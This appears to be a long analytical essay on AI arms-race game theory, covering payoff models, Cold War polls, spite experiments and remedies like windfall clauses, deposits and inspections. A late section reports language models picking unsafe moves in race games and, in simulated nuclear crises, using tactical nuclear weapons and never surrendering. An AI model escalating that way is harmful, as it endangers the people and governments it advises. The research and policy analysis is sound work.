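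The cancellation depends on the rival deploying its AI if the player doesn't. Suppose the rival would do so only with probability r. Waiting then costs r(1 − π)|D| instead of the full (1 − π)|D|, and deploying is better than waiting if

V > (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)|D|)/π.

With an investment of 1 and an even chance of safety, this simplifies to V > 2 + (1 − r)|D|.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the player waits (r) | Prize needed if doom costs 10 | Prize needed if doom costs 100 | Prize needed if doom costs 1,000 |
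|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 3 | 12 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 | 502 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one, where the player is certain that its rival will deploy. If there is even a 1% chance that waiting would mean nobody deploys, a bad enough disaster will deter the player. Compton's initial intuition is therefore correct outside the top row. But the effect can be small, since a player that is 99% sure its rival will deploy is deterred only a hundredth as much as one that is sure its rival will wait.

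The race between A and B shows the same thing. Suppose doom becomes ten times worse for both, going from −50 to −500, while p stays at 0.1. If B races, A gets −50 by racing and −59 by pausing. Racing is still better by 9, just as it was before. But if B pauses, racing alone is now worth −41 to A instead of 4, so A would rather pause as well. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. (Roussel and colleagues also found that a greater cost of catastrophe favors a pause.)

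A player's own choice may affect r too, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports this. According to the University of Chicago, if one firm in the model can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. The commitment must be convincing because a firm that pauses in secret, or that could resume at any moment, gives its rivals little reason to change their plans.

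### If the leader has time to wait

Tan's cancellation also requires the rival to deploy at about the same moment, with an AI no safer than the player's own. These conditions may not hold when the player has a real lead. Suppose its rival is a year behind, and another year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe AI from 50% to 60%. If the prize is worth 4 and doom is worth −100, deploying now is worth −49 and letting the rival deploy next year is worth −40. The leader does better by waiting, even though it is then certain to lose the race. It would deploy now only for a prize above 22, or above 202 if doom were worth −1,000.

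This works only if somebody uses the extra year to make AI safer. It also works less well in a close race, because a lead of two weeks would allow only two weeks of research.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which the leader can wait for safety research to catch up. In this model only the firm that is ahead creates danger, so a leader that pauses can reduce the danger for a while, even when its rival never stops.

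In one example, safety research advances half as fast as the firms can develop AI. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The result depends on the rate at which disaster would arrive in a race, averaged in a way that reflects the disaster's cost to the firms.

The firms race when this rate is below 0.5, and may race or hold back when it is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

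At a rate of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.40 times their initial profit by keeping pace with safety research and about 0.34 times by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start, so it races, even though both firms would be better off if both held back.

These results are about how likely disaster is rather than how bad it is, because a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society. In Tan's model, the same concern would change nothing, because a player that waits can't prevent the disaster.

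### Doom that nobody prefers

Every player in Tan's model prefers defeat to doom. A player whose rival succeeds gets 0, the same as if nobody had built the AI. If the prize is 4 and doom has a payoff of -100, each player has an enmity of about 0.04, meaning it would accept at most a 4% risk of doom to win rather than lose safely. It still deploys an AI with a 50% risk of doom because it expects to face that risk in any case.

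Leaders would be trapped in a suicide region even if they didn't prefer doom to defeat, though people can easily confuse the two. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, and explains their race by saying that states see "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" as worse than a likely catastrophe. Some leaders may feel that way, but the trap doesn't require it.

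Fear of defeat does make the trap worse, because only the follower suffers a defeat, so its harm doesn't cancel out. Raising the harm of defeat by 10 strengthens the case for going first as much as raising the prize by 10. Suppose a player is 90% sure its rival will deploy, and the harm of doom is 100. If defeat does no harm, the player needs a prize of 12 before it will deploy. If the harm of defeat is 10, it needs a prize of only 3. If the harm is more than about 13, it will deploy for no prize at all. At that point the player still considers doom more than seven times as bad as defeat, so a fairly ordinary fear of losing can offset what remains of its fear of disaster.

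Polborn reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone deploys first. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but disaster follows if the most reckless player crosses an unknown limit. If everyone else drops all restrictions, a player that keeps some is more likely to lose and makes nobody safer. When the players choose at the same time, dropping all restrictions is therefore always an equilibrium, no matter how small the prize or how terrible the disaster.

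A worse disaster makes it easier for the players to hold back together. Suppose two players compete for a prize, the disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology. They can sustain restraint only if becoming 1% more reckless would cut the chance of survival by at least 0.024%. If the disaster were ten times worse, a cut of 0.0025% could be enough. But this depends entirely on the player that most wants to win. If only the others come to fear the disaster more, restraint is no easier than before. Polborn adds that players who choose in turn, rather than at the same time, can avoid an unnecessarily reckless equilibrium.

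Turn-taking helps because each player can see what the other has done. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine two firms that can each stop permanently. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop, provided the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop as well. This point comes earlier when the danger is greater. In one example, doubling the danger at every stage cuts the furthest level the firms can reach from about 3.5 to 1.7.

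This reasoning fails if news of a stop travels too slowly. When one firm stops first, its rival pulls ahead and keeps adding to the danger, so both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The reasoning also fails if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster, even when both firms are reasonable and would otherwise have stopped together.

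### Would a warning help?

Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten the racers into slowing down before a larger one, as many people hope. A "warning shot", such as an AI that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, might convince players that doom would be worse than they had thought, but the added harm cancels out of their decision about whether to race. If each player also thinks its own AI is the safer one, the warning increases the saviour premium and speeds up the race.

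This is too pessimistic if the warning also changes what players expect of each other. A government that sees its rival badly frightened may become less sure that the rival will go ahead, and the severity of the disaster then affects its own decision again. A warning might also make players think disaster is more likely, not just worse.

The events of 2026 give some support to both views. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for slower progress (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

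Tan's model gives a reason to expect appeals like these from people who keep racing. When the prize is 4, an agreement that nobody will deploy leaves the leader 49 better off if doom means a loss of 100, and 499 better off if it means a loss of 1,000. A worse disaster may therefore not make a company stop alone, but still give it a much stronger reason to want rules for everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies calling for regulation may not be acting only from public spirit, since common rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

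It is harder to say whether the real racers are in the suicide region. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. But leaders who thought the warnings exaggerated would have done the same. With an investment of 1, a loss from doom of 100 and a 1% chance of doom, deploying is worth the risk for any prize above about 2. A leader with those beliefs isn't trapped, though the beliefs may be badly mistaken.

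A better test is to ask what a racer would do if its rivals stopped. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Someone who raced only because others were racing would give that answer, although no one has to act on it while the others are still racing.

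## Evidence that people accept shared ruin to avoid losing

An executive who promises to pause if everyone else does may be sincere, but gives up nothing by making the promise. Most of the evidence about how people rank doom and defeat has the same weakness, because it comes from hypothetical poll questions, a few letters written during the Cuban missile crisis, and experiments in which people gamble with small sums. It also mixes up preferring doom to defeat, accepting a risk of doom to avoid defeat, and being driven toward doom by a race that nobody wants. Plenty of evidence shows that people accept risks and match a reckless rival, but very little shows that anyone prefers doom to defeat.

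### Nuclear war or communist rule?

According to White's *Seeing Red*, Gallup asked Americans in the 1960s whether they would fight an all-out nuclear war or live under communist rule if they had to choose, and 80 percent said they would fight.

Europeans answered similar questions very differently. Time reported a British Gallup poll from the Berlin crisis, and Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability* reported a West German one from around 1981.

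| Where and when | Alternatives | War | Communist rule | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960s | Fight an all-out nuclear war, or live under communist rule | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Britain, Berlin crisis | "Would you rather be Red than dead?" | 21% | 31% | 48% |
| West Germany, about 1981 | Avoid war even if it meant a Communist regime, or fight | 27% | 48% | 25% |

Some of the gap must reflect real differences between the countries. West Germany would have been the battlefield, and only one Briton in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war. But the questions also differed. Americans could choose to fight, which sounds brave and leaves open the possibility of winning, while the choice given to Britons was death, and nearly half of them refused to answer.

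People were much more willing to fight when the question left out nuclear war, even in Europe. Worry about the old slogan "better red than dead" led the US government to commission surveys in four countries, which Crespi (1981) reported in *Western European Public Opinion on Defense: A Return to Better Red Than Dead?* In 1983 the political scientists Bruce Russett and Donald DeLuca reported answers to a question about whether it was better to fight in defense of one's country or accept Russian domination. Only 19% of West Germans preferred domination, as did 17% of Italians, 13% of the French and 12% of Britons. A West German politician could therefore have cited polls to show either that the public would rather submit or that it would rather fight.

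### Did they expect to die?

People who choose nuclear war over communism prefer doom to defeat only if they expect the war to be ruinous. Several months after the Cuban missile crisis, Gallup asked Americans to rate their own chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war. Five percent said very good, 37% said 50-50 and 52% said poor.

Suppose a life in freedom is worth 1, death is worth 0, and a person expects to be free if they survive the war. With an even chance of survival, they should fight if life under communism seems less than half as good as life in freedom. With only a 10% chance, it would have to seem less than a tenth as good. In both cases, the person is risking death to avoid defeat but still ranks death below communist rule.

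In the two American polls, 80% said they would fight and 52% thought their chances were poor, so at least 32% of the public must have been in both groups, assuming that opinion hadn't changed much between the polls. In Britain, only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving, so at least 18% chose war without thinking they had one.

These respondents come closest to wanting doom, but a poor chance of survival is still more than zero. They may also have expected their children, their country or at least the rest of the world to survive. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave none of these, and no pollster in either country asked about that outcome.

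Some Americans may also have been afraid to give the other answer. According to White, 72% of Americans in 1954 thought it was a good idea to report to the FBI any neighbors suspected of being communists. Only 6% told interviewers they would rather live under communism, which is probably an undercount.

### What people feared about losing

The polls hint at why people dreaded defeat. In a 1983 survey that White cites, 91% of Americans agreed that people in communist countries risked jail by speaking their minds, and 75% agreed that people there always had to be afraid of the police. Fears like these are an absolute reason to resist, because they concern life after losing.

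In April 1971 Gallup asked what would upset people more about losing in Vietnam. Fifty-eight percent said a communist takeover of South Vietnam, and 18% said a humiliating military defeat for the United States. This suggests that people cared less about humiliation than about what happened to South Vietnam, though some may have hated the takeover mainly because it was a victory for the enemy.

In the same poll, 54% wanted to end the war with the best available compromise, even if it might eventually let the communists take over, and 37% wanted to fight on. Americans were giving up another country, which is much easier than giving up their own. But by then the choice was real and its consequences were known, and most people preferred risking defeat to fighting on.

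People who would fight rather than surrender may also want both sides to disarm. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* reports a May 1982 poll in which half of Americans wanted to move toward nuclear disarmament only if the Soviet Union agreed to disarm too. Another 14% would have done it alone, and 28% opposed it altogether. But in September 1979, only 21% thought the Russians could be trusted to keep agreements to relax tensions, while 71% thought they couldn't. Half the public had the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, who wants to cooperate if the other side does, but most people lacked the trust to act on them. This is evidence that the race was driving people, and it is compatible with their hating communism.

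Fears about the other side's preferences can also change quickly. In a Roper poll in the autumn of 1979, 18% of Americans said that Russia sought global domination and would risk a major war to get it. By February 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 39% said so. Soviet leaders probably did not become twice as willing to risk a world war in those few months. During a pause between AI powers, a similar scare could leave each side with too little confidence in the other to maintain the pause.

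### A question nobody seems to have asked about AI

No pollster appears to have asked people in 2025 or 2026 to choose between a Chinese victory in AI and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Pollsters tend to ask about a milder trade-off. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This shows that most Americans don't want a reckless race in general, but not what they would accept to stop China from winning one.

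A better question would ask people to choose between China building superintelligence safely and the United States building it first, but with some chance that it kills everyone. The pollster could vary that chance among respondents, from 1% to 100%. The highest risk a person would accept would measure that person's enmity. Anyone who chose the American AI at 100% would be choosing certain doom over defeat. The Cold War slogans did not distinguish that person from someone who would accept a risk of at most 5%.

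### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

Fidel Castro may have asked Nikita Khrushchev for nuclear war in a private letter on 26 October 1962, while American forces prepared to attack Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Such a request, made during a real crisis, would be better evidence than any poll.

Castro expected an attack within 24 to 72 hours, probably an air strike rather than a full invasion. But if the Americans did invade to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. An invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, he argued, however "harsh and terrible" the solution.

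Khrushchev replied on 30 October, two days after he had agreed to withdraw the missiles. He took Castro to be proposing a nuclear first strike, and said it would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first. Communists fought imperialism to win, he wrote, and dying would not help them win. Castro answered the next day that Khrushchev had misunderstood. He said he had meant that once the Americans had invaded Cuba, where Soviet troops were stationed, Moscow should not give them the chance to strike first by hesitating, and that he had not suggested attacking in the middle of the crisis.

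Aleksandr Alekseev, the Soviet ambassador who helped Castro with the letter, later recalled asking him whether he wanted the Soviet Union to launch first. By Alekseev's account, Castro didn't want to put it that way, but said that in some circumstances they shouldn't wait for the enemy's treachery. So the dispute is partly about how much the condition mattered, since Castro insisted on it and Khrushchev overlooked it. Either way, Castro was asking for a nuclear attack on the United States in response to an invasion that might have been fought entirely with conventional weapons.

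This still doesn't prove that he preferred doom to defeat. If he believed that an invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever the Soviet Union did, he could have wanted the Soviets to strike first and still regarded the war as the worst possible outcome. The letter emphasizes denying the Americans the first blow, which fits this reading well.

Castro may also have thought that Cuba had nothing left to lose. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he said that he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons against an invasion, and that he had expected Cuba to disappear in the resulting war. If so, his position resembled that of the ruler who expects to be executed after a defeat. When invasion and nuclear war would both end a leader's country, a wider war adds little to the loss, and a small wish for revenge or a hope that socialism will survive elsewhere is enough to make the wider war look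 better.

Khrushchev, by contrast, accepted a limited defeat in the same crisis to avoid a risk of nuclear war. Losing the missile bases was embarrassing, but the Soviet Union would survive it, and he had a promise that the Americans wouldn't invade Cuba. His choice is good evidence that a superpower's leader can back down, but we can infer little from it about what he would have done if backing down had meant the conquest of the Soviet Union.

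In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro whether his advice to Khrushchev still seemed logical. Castro said that, knowing what he knew by then, "it wasn't worth it all."

### Paying to make someone else poorer

Economists have looked for spite by letting people pay to destroy other people's money. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald ran one of the first such experiments, published in 2001. Participants earned money by betting, and some also received extra money. Everyone could then anonymously "burn" other people's earnings by giving up some of their own. Nearly two thirds did so, many of them even when it cost 25 cents to destroy a dollar. The richest participants lost the most.

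In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh paired strangers who each had some money and could destroy the other's. The players had nothing to gain from doing so and had done each other no harm. Yet when they didn't have to fear retaliation, they destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions.

These results show that some people will hurt others for no material gain, but the spite they reveal is fairly weak. Paying 25 cents to destroy a dollar requires a k (the weight on a rival's result) of only 0.25. Player A would need a k above two thirds to prefer doom to defeat, which is equivalent to being willing to pay more than about 67 cents to destroy a dollar.

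The level of spite seen in the laboratory, a k of 0.25, could still undermine a pause in an AI race. It is more than enough to turn the stag hunt that A and B play at a 20% chance of doom back into a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Spite vs. Risk* (2021), Oliver Kirchkamp and Wladislaw Mill looked for spite in an auction that works more like a race. The higher bidder wins the prize, but both bidders pay the lower bid. This resembles two companies spending money until one gives up. A bidder who expects to lose can make the winner pay more by staying in longer, but has to pay the same amount.

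People often bid more in such auctions than a purely selfish player would. Kirchkamp and Mill compared two explanations, spite and a dislike of risk, which predict different patterns of bidding. Spite fitted the bids better, and a separate measure of each person's spite was also consistent with how they bid. Since staying in the auction also offers a chance of winning, overbidding takes less spite than paying purely for destruction would. Racing to build AI also offers a chance of winning, so to outsiders, a government that kept racing partly to hurt its rival would look much like one that hoped to win.

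The *ultimatum game* is the closest experiment to a choice of certain shared loss. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject an offer of $2 out of $10, giving up $2 to make the other player lose $8, which again requires a k of only 0.25. Some of them may be punishing unfairness rather than trying to avoid coming second.

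In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India, with stakes of up to many months' income. Players rejected fewer low offers as the stakes rose, and almost none when the stakes were highest. People who won't give up a few months' pay to spite a rival seem unlikely to sacrifice everyone they know to do it.

But the villagers who accepted a low offer ended up richer than before, whereas the loser of an AI race might expect to be conquered. These experiments are therefore better evidence against people choosing shared ruin out of pride or envy than against them choosing it out of terror.

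### An AI race for two pounds

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is the most direct test so far of how people behave in an AI race. Pairs of people chose between safe moves and faster, unsafe ones. The winner of each race got a £2 prize, and a tied pair shared it. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment.

A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60%, a player who made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

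The table shows how often people chose the unsafe move after the first round, alongside what different ways of playing would earn on average in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64.0% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 55.8% |
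| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But caution is hard to sustain, because a player who is reckless just once against a careful rival wins the whole prize and takes only a small risk. If the rival is always reckless, a player who stays careful is sure to lose and earns about 11 pence. Matching the rival earns slightly more, even at the 90% maximum.

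People in this experiment had ordinary selfish reasons to take risks, so spite or a preference for ruin over defeat isn't needed to explain their choices. The results are mainly evidence that the race drove people to take risks. An opponent's unsafe move roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe next. People who had picked riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to play unsafe, which also suggests that competition mattered more than a taste for danger.

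People did take somewhat more risks when the maximum was 10%. Some may not have worked out how much worse unsafe play was at 90% than at 60%, and a £2 prize gave them little reason to try.

The weak effect of falling behind also depended on the players' previous moves. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind took more risks if both players had just moved safely. But among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to make another than those who were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these patterns as causal.

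The risk was private, so the loser kept their own small earnings even if the winner suffered a setback. The experiment could test whether people accept shared ruin if a setback wiped out both players' earnings and a player who was certain to lose could choose to cause one. Most players would presumably decline if they had earned a lot, but some might accept if they had only 11 pence to lose. Raising the loser's earnings until nobody chose ruin would show how bad defeat has to be before people prefer that neither side gets anything.

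### Language models in the same race

How AI models behave in such games could also matter, because governments and companies may ask them for advice or let them make some decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

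Individual people varied far more than runs of the same model. The researchers sorted the human players into four types. The cautious type made up 39% of the people, 99% of GPT-5-nano's runs, and none of the runs by two of the Gemini models. Many governments relying on the same model might therefore all be cautious or all be reckless, whereas human advisers would disagree.

A model's apparent willingness to take risks can also depend on a sentence or two in its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20% of the time when it was in the lead. This fell to 6% when the instructions described its company's executive as very cautious about risk, and rose to 63% when they described the executive as very tolerant of risk. Without a description, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead, but with the risk-tolerant description it took fewer.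 Since a description can reverse the pattern, it makes little sense to ask what this model "really" prefers.

It isn't clear that all the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story then changed the choices when P stood for safe, but not when Q did. Larger models may well do better, but like the Cold War polls, these games can measure a reaction to the wording instead of the preference they are supposed to measure.

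*neuralFOMO*, published in December 2025, looked for something like envy in models. It let them allocate points between themselves and another model, and also put them in workplace scenarios where a colleague got unfair recognition. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to pull the other model down to make the results more equal, while Mistral Small 3.2 concentrated on its own score. A model that prefers to pull a rival down to its own level could also prefer shared doom to defeat. But the points had no value, so the models gave up nothing of value by pulling the other model down.

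*GT-HarmBench* (2026) contains 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Fifteen leading models chose the action best for everyone in only 62% of cases. Changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, improved the results by as much as 18%. Some of the remaining 38% must be ordinary self-interest, because defecting is the selfish choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The benchmark is therefore mostly evidence about how models get driven into bad outcomes and how changes to the rules can help.

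Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, came closer to testing the choice between defeat and ruin in early 2026, when he simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered, however badly it was losing. Such behavior would be a bad sign in an adviser to a president, but refusing to surrender didn't mean choosing annihilation, because a losing model could usually keep fighting without starting an all-out nuclear war.

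## Changing what losing means: shared prizes, liability and verified limits

No model surrendered in Payne's simulated crises, but a real government's choice would depend partly on the terms it was offered. Anyone who wants a losing government to slow down can improve the outcome of defeat (L), make the government liable for recklessness, or give it better reason to believe that its rival will hold back too. Designers of these remedies usually assume that players rank doom last. Only some of the remedies also work on a player who prefers doom to defeat.

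### Giving the winnings away

Under a *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. The teams would rather keep the money, and *donation enmity* measures how much they mind giving it away, on a scale where keeping it is 0 and a disaster is 1. The teams then choose their safety levels as if their enmity had fallen from e to

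e(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × donation enmity).

Enmity falls because the winner and the loser get the same benefit from the donated part, so only the rest is worth competing for. The table shows the effect on two teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ = 1 and a donation enmity of 0.2. The paper only considers enmity up to 1, so the last two rows extend its formula.

| Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster with no clause | Winner donates 50% | Winner donates 90% |
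|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 67% | 45% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% | 41% |

In theory, a large enough donation can even change whether a team prefers doom to defeat. A team with an enmity of 1.5 stops preferring doom once the winner has to donate more than about 38% of the prize. For a team with an enmity of 4, the threshold is 79%.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, but they often have good reason to sign. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, and the leader therefore chooses a safety of 0.5. A pledge to give away 56% of the winnings is just enough to make full safety the leader's best choice. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the laggard's from 0.25 to 0.67. The leader gains despite the pledge because it no longer has a 50% chance of destroying everything.

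These results assume that the prize can be divided like money, but a country that expects to be conquered fears for its independence more than for its share of the prize. Suppose it values winning at W = 10, losing at L = −60 and shared doom at D = −50, so it prefers doom to defeat. If the winner paid the loser half of what victory was worth, W would fall to 5 and L would rise to −55, which is still worse than doom. A believable guarantee of independence might raise L to −20 without any payment, and the country's enmity would fall from 1.17 to 0.5.

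### Splitting the prize with the loser

Tan considers giving part of the prize directly to the loser. In Tan's model, players rush to deploy AI for prizes that don't justify the risk, because a player that waits suffers the same catastrophe as one that leads. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, leading is better than following only when

V > I / (π(1 − 2S)).

As S approaches one half, the two positions become equally good and the reason to hurry disappears. The table uses an investment (I) of 1 and an even chance that the AI is safe (π = 0.5).

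| Loser's share of the prize | Leading beats following if V is above | Deploying beats having no AI if doom costs 10 and V is above | Deploying beats having no AI if doom costs 100 and V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 136 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | 170 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 | 187 |
| 49.5% | 200 | 24 | 202 |

By Tan's equations, the gap between the two thresholds closes when the loser gets about 45% of the prize if the harm from doom is set at 10, and about 49.5% if it is set at 100. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the first threshold only from 2 to 4, so a small share offered as a gesture of goodwill probably won't slow the race.

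The loser also has to believe that the winner will pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. If both players think there is a 10% chance that the winner will keep everything, a promised share of 50% is worth only 45%, which is no longer quite enough even when doom counts as a loss of 10.

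In Tan's model, a rival's safe victory does not harm the loser, but we can add a harm, c, that the loser suffers if the rival's AI works. Leading is then better than following whenever (1 − 2S)πV + πc is greater than I, where S is the loser's share of the prize V, π is the chance that the AI works, and I is the investment. An equal split removes the first term. If the harm from doom is 10 and the harm from defeat is 12, the second term is 6, well above the investment of 1, so the player still rushes to go first. For a prize of 20, it would wait only if the loser got more than three quarters of the prize, and a winner is unlikely to give that much to an enemy it has just beaten. If a guarantee of safety cut the harm from defeat to below 2, an equal split would be enough to make the player wait.

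Such a guarantee is hard to give, because nobody could enforce it against a winner with overwhelming power. The loser would have more reason to trust something it still controlled, such as nuclear weapons on hidden submarines or data centers. The two sides could also try to build a system that neither can use without the other's consent, although a superintelligence might find a way around that restriction.

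Sharing the prize affects spiteful players in a less obvious way. The earlier player whose k (the weight on its rival's result) was 0.9 prefers doom to a harmless defeat if doom is less than nine times as bad as victory is good. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, that limit falls to 4.25, because this player values each dollar it gains and, almost as much, each dollar its rival gives up. With a share of about 47%, it never prefers doom. But if doom is bad enough, no division of the prize will satisfy a player whose k is 1.1, because it would choose doom even over its own victory. Money also won't help much if a leader can't bear to come second.

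### Making recklessness expensive

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out the way a shared catastrophe does. Tan suggests requiring a deposit from anyone who wants to deploy very powerful AI. An independent custodian would hold the money, and a developer who deployed without a safety certificate would forfeit it. In the example above, with no prize-sharing, each unit of deposit raises the threshold for deployment by one unit. A deposit as large as the player's own loss from doom closes the gap between the two thresholds. Tan recommends a deposit twice that size, to cover both players' losses.

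Nobody can collect a fine after extinction, so Tan proposes that the regulator take the money beforehand. This is right, but Tan's formula doesn't quite match it, because it counts the deposit as lost only when the AI turns out to be unsafe. If everyone is dead, losing a deposit makes nothing worse. Tan's verbal rule is better, because a developer that skips certification loses its deposit even if the AI works. The deposit then acts like an extra investment cost, and at even odds of safety, a deposit of 10 deters as much as one of 20 does in the formula.

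Tan admits that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. The scheme is more practical for disasters that people would survive, such as a long power grid failure. A smaller deposit still helps, and a regulator that required one would also be requiring a safety certificate, which may be more valuable than the deposit.

A deposit can deter a player that prefers doom to defeat, but it has to be larger. If the prize is worth 4 and defeat does no harm, a forfeit of just over 1 is enough to make a player wait. If defeat costs 12, the forfeit has to be above 7. Tan notes that a leader may rationally give up its deposit as the price of total dominance. And while the American government could demand deposits from American companies, nobody can demand one from the American government. (The threat of sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction is a crude substitute.)

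### Making cheating visible

Verification can reassure a player without changing its view of defeat. Suppose two sides agree to pause and let inspectors monitor each other's chips and data centers. If the inspectors catch a secret project early enough, the other side can resume racing without having lost anything. A player that pauses is then hurt only if its rival cheats and the inspectors fail to catch it in time, so it needs less confidence that the rival will pause. The table shows how much confidence it needs in the earlier example, with W = 10, D = −100 and p = 30%.

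| Value of defeat (L) | No inspectors | They catch 50% of cheats in time | They catch 90% | They catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 0.3% |
| −200 | 76% | 62% | 24% | 3% |
| −1000 | 94% | 88% | 61% | 13% |

Good inspections make a pause much easier to accept, even for the players in the last two rows, who prefer doom to defeat. Inspections should also reduce cheating, since a country that expects to be caught gains little by trying.

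The weak point is the phrase "in time", because inspectors who discover a project a week before it produces superintelligence may be too late. Tan describes a related danger, which is that monitoring encourages caution early in a race but can provoke recklessness near the end. While both sides are far from finishing, the leader can see that it isn't about to be overtaken, so it can be careful. Near the end, the laggard can see that it is about to lose, and it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with prize-sharing. But a laggard that fears subjugation is the most likely to panic and the least likely to be calmed by a share of the profits.

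Inspectors may also learn things that would help a rival. The independent evaluator METR faced this problem when studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which may be a reasonable compromise when readers trust the evaluator. But Chinese and American officials would have no reason to accept the word of an evaluator from the other country about evidence they can't see.

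### Paying the laggard in knowledge

A leader could also offer the laggard a deal before the race is over. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares its other technical discoveries.

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but that deal can fail because the leader has less to fear from the laggard, and less reason to keep paying, as its lead grows. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that this threat can sustain the agreement even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

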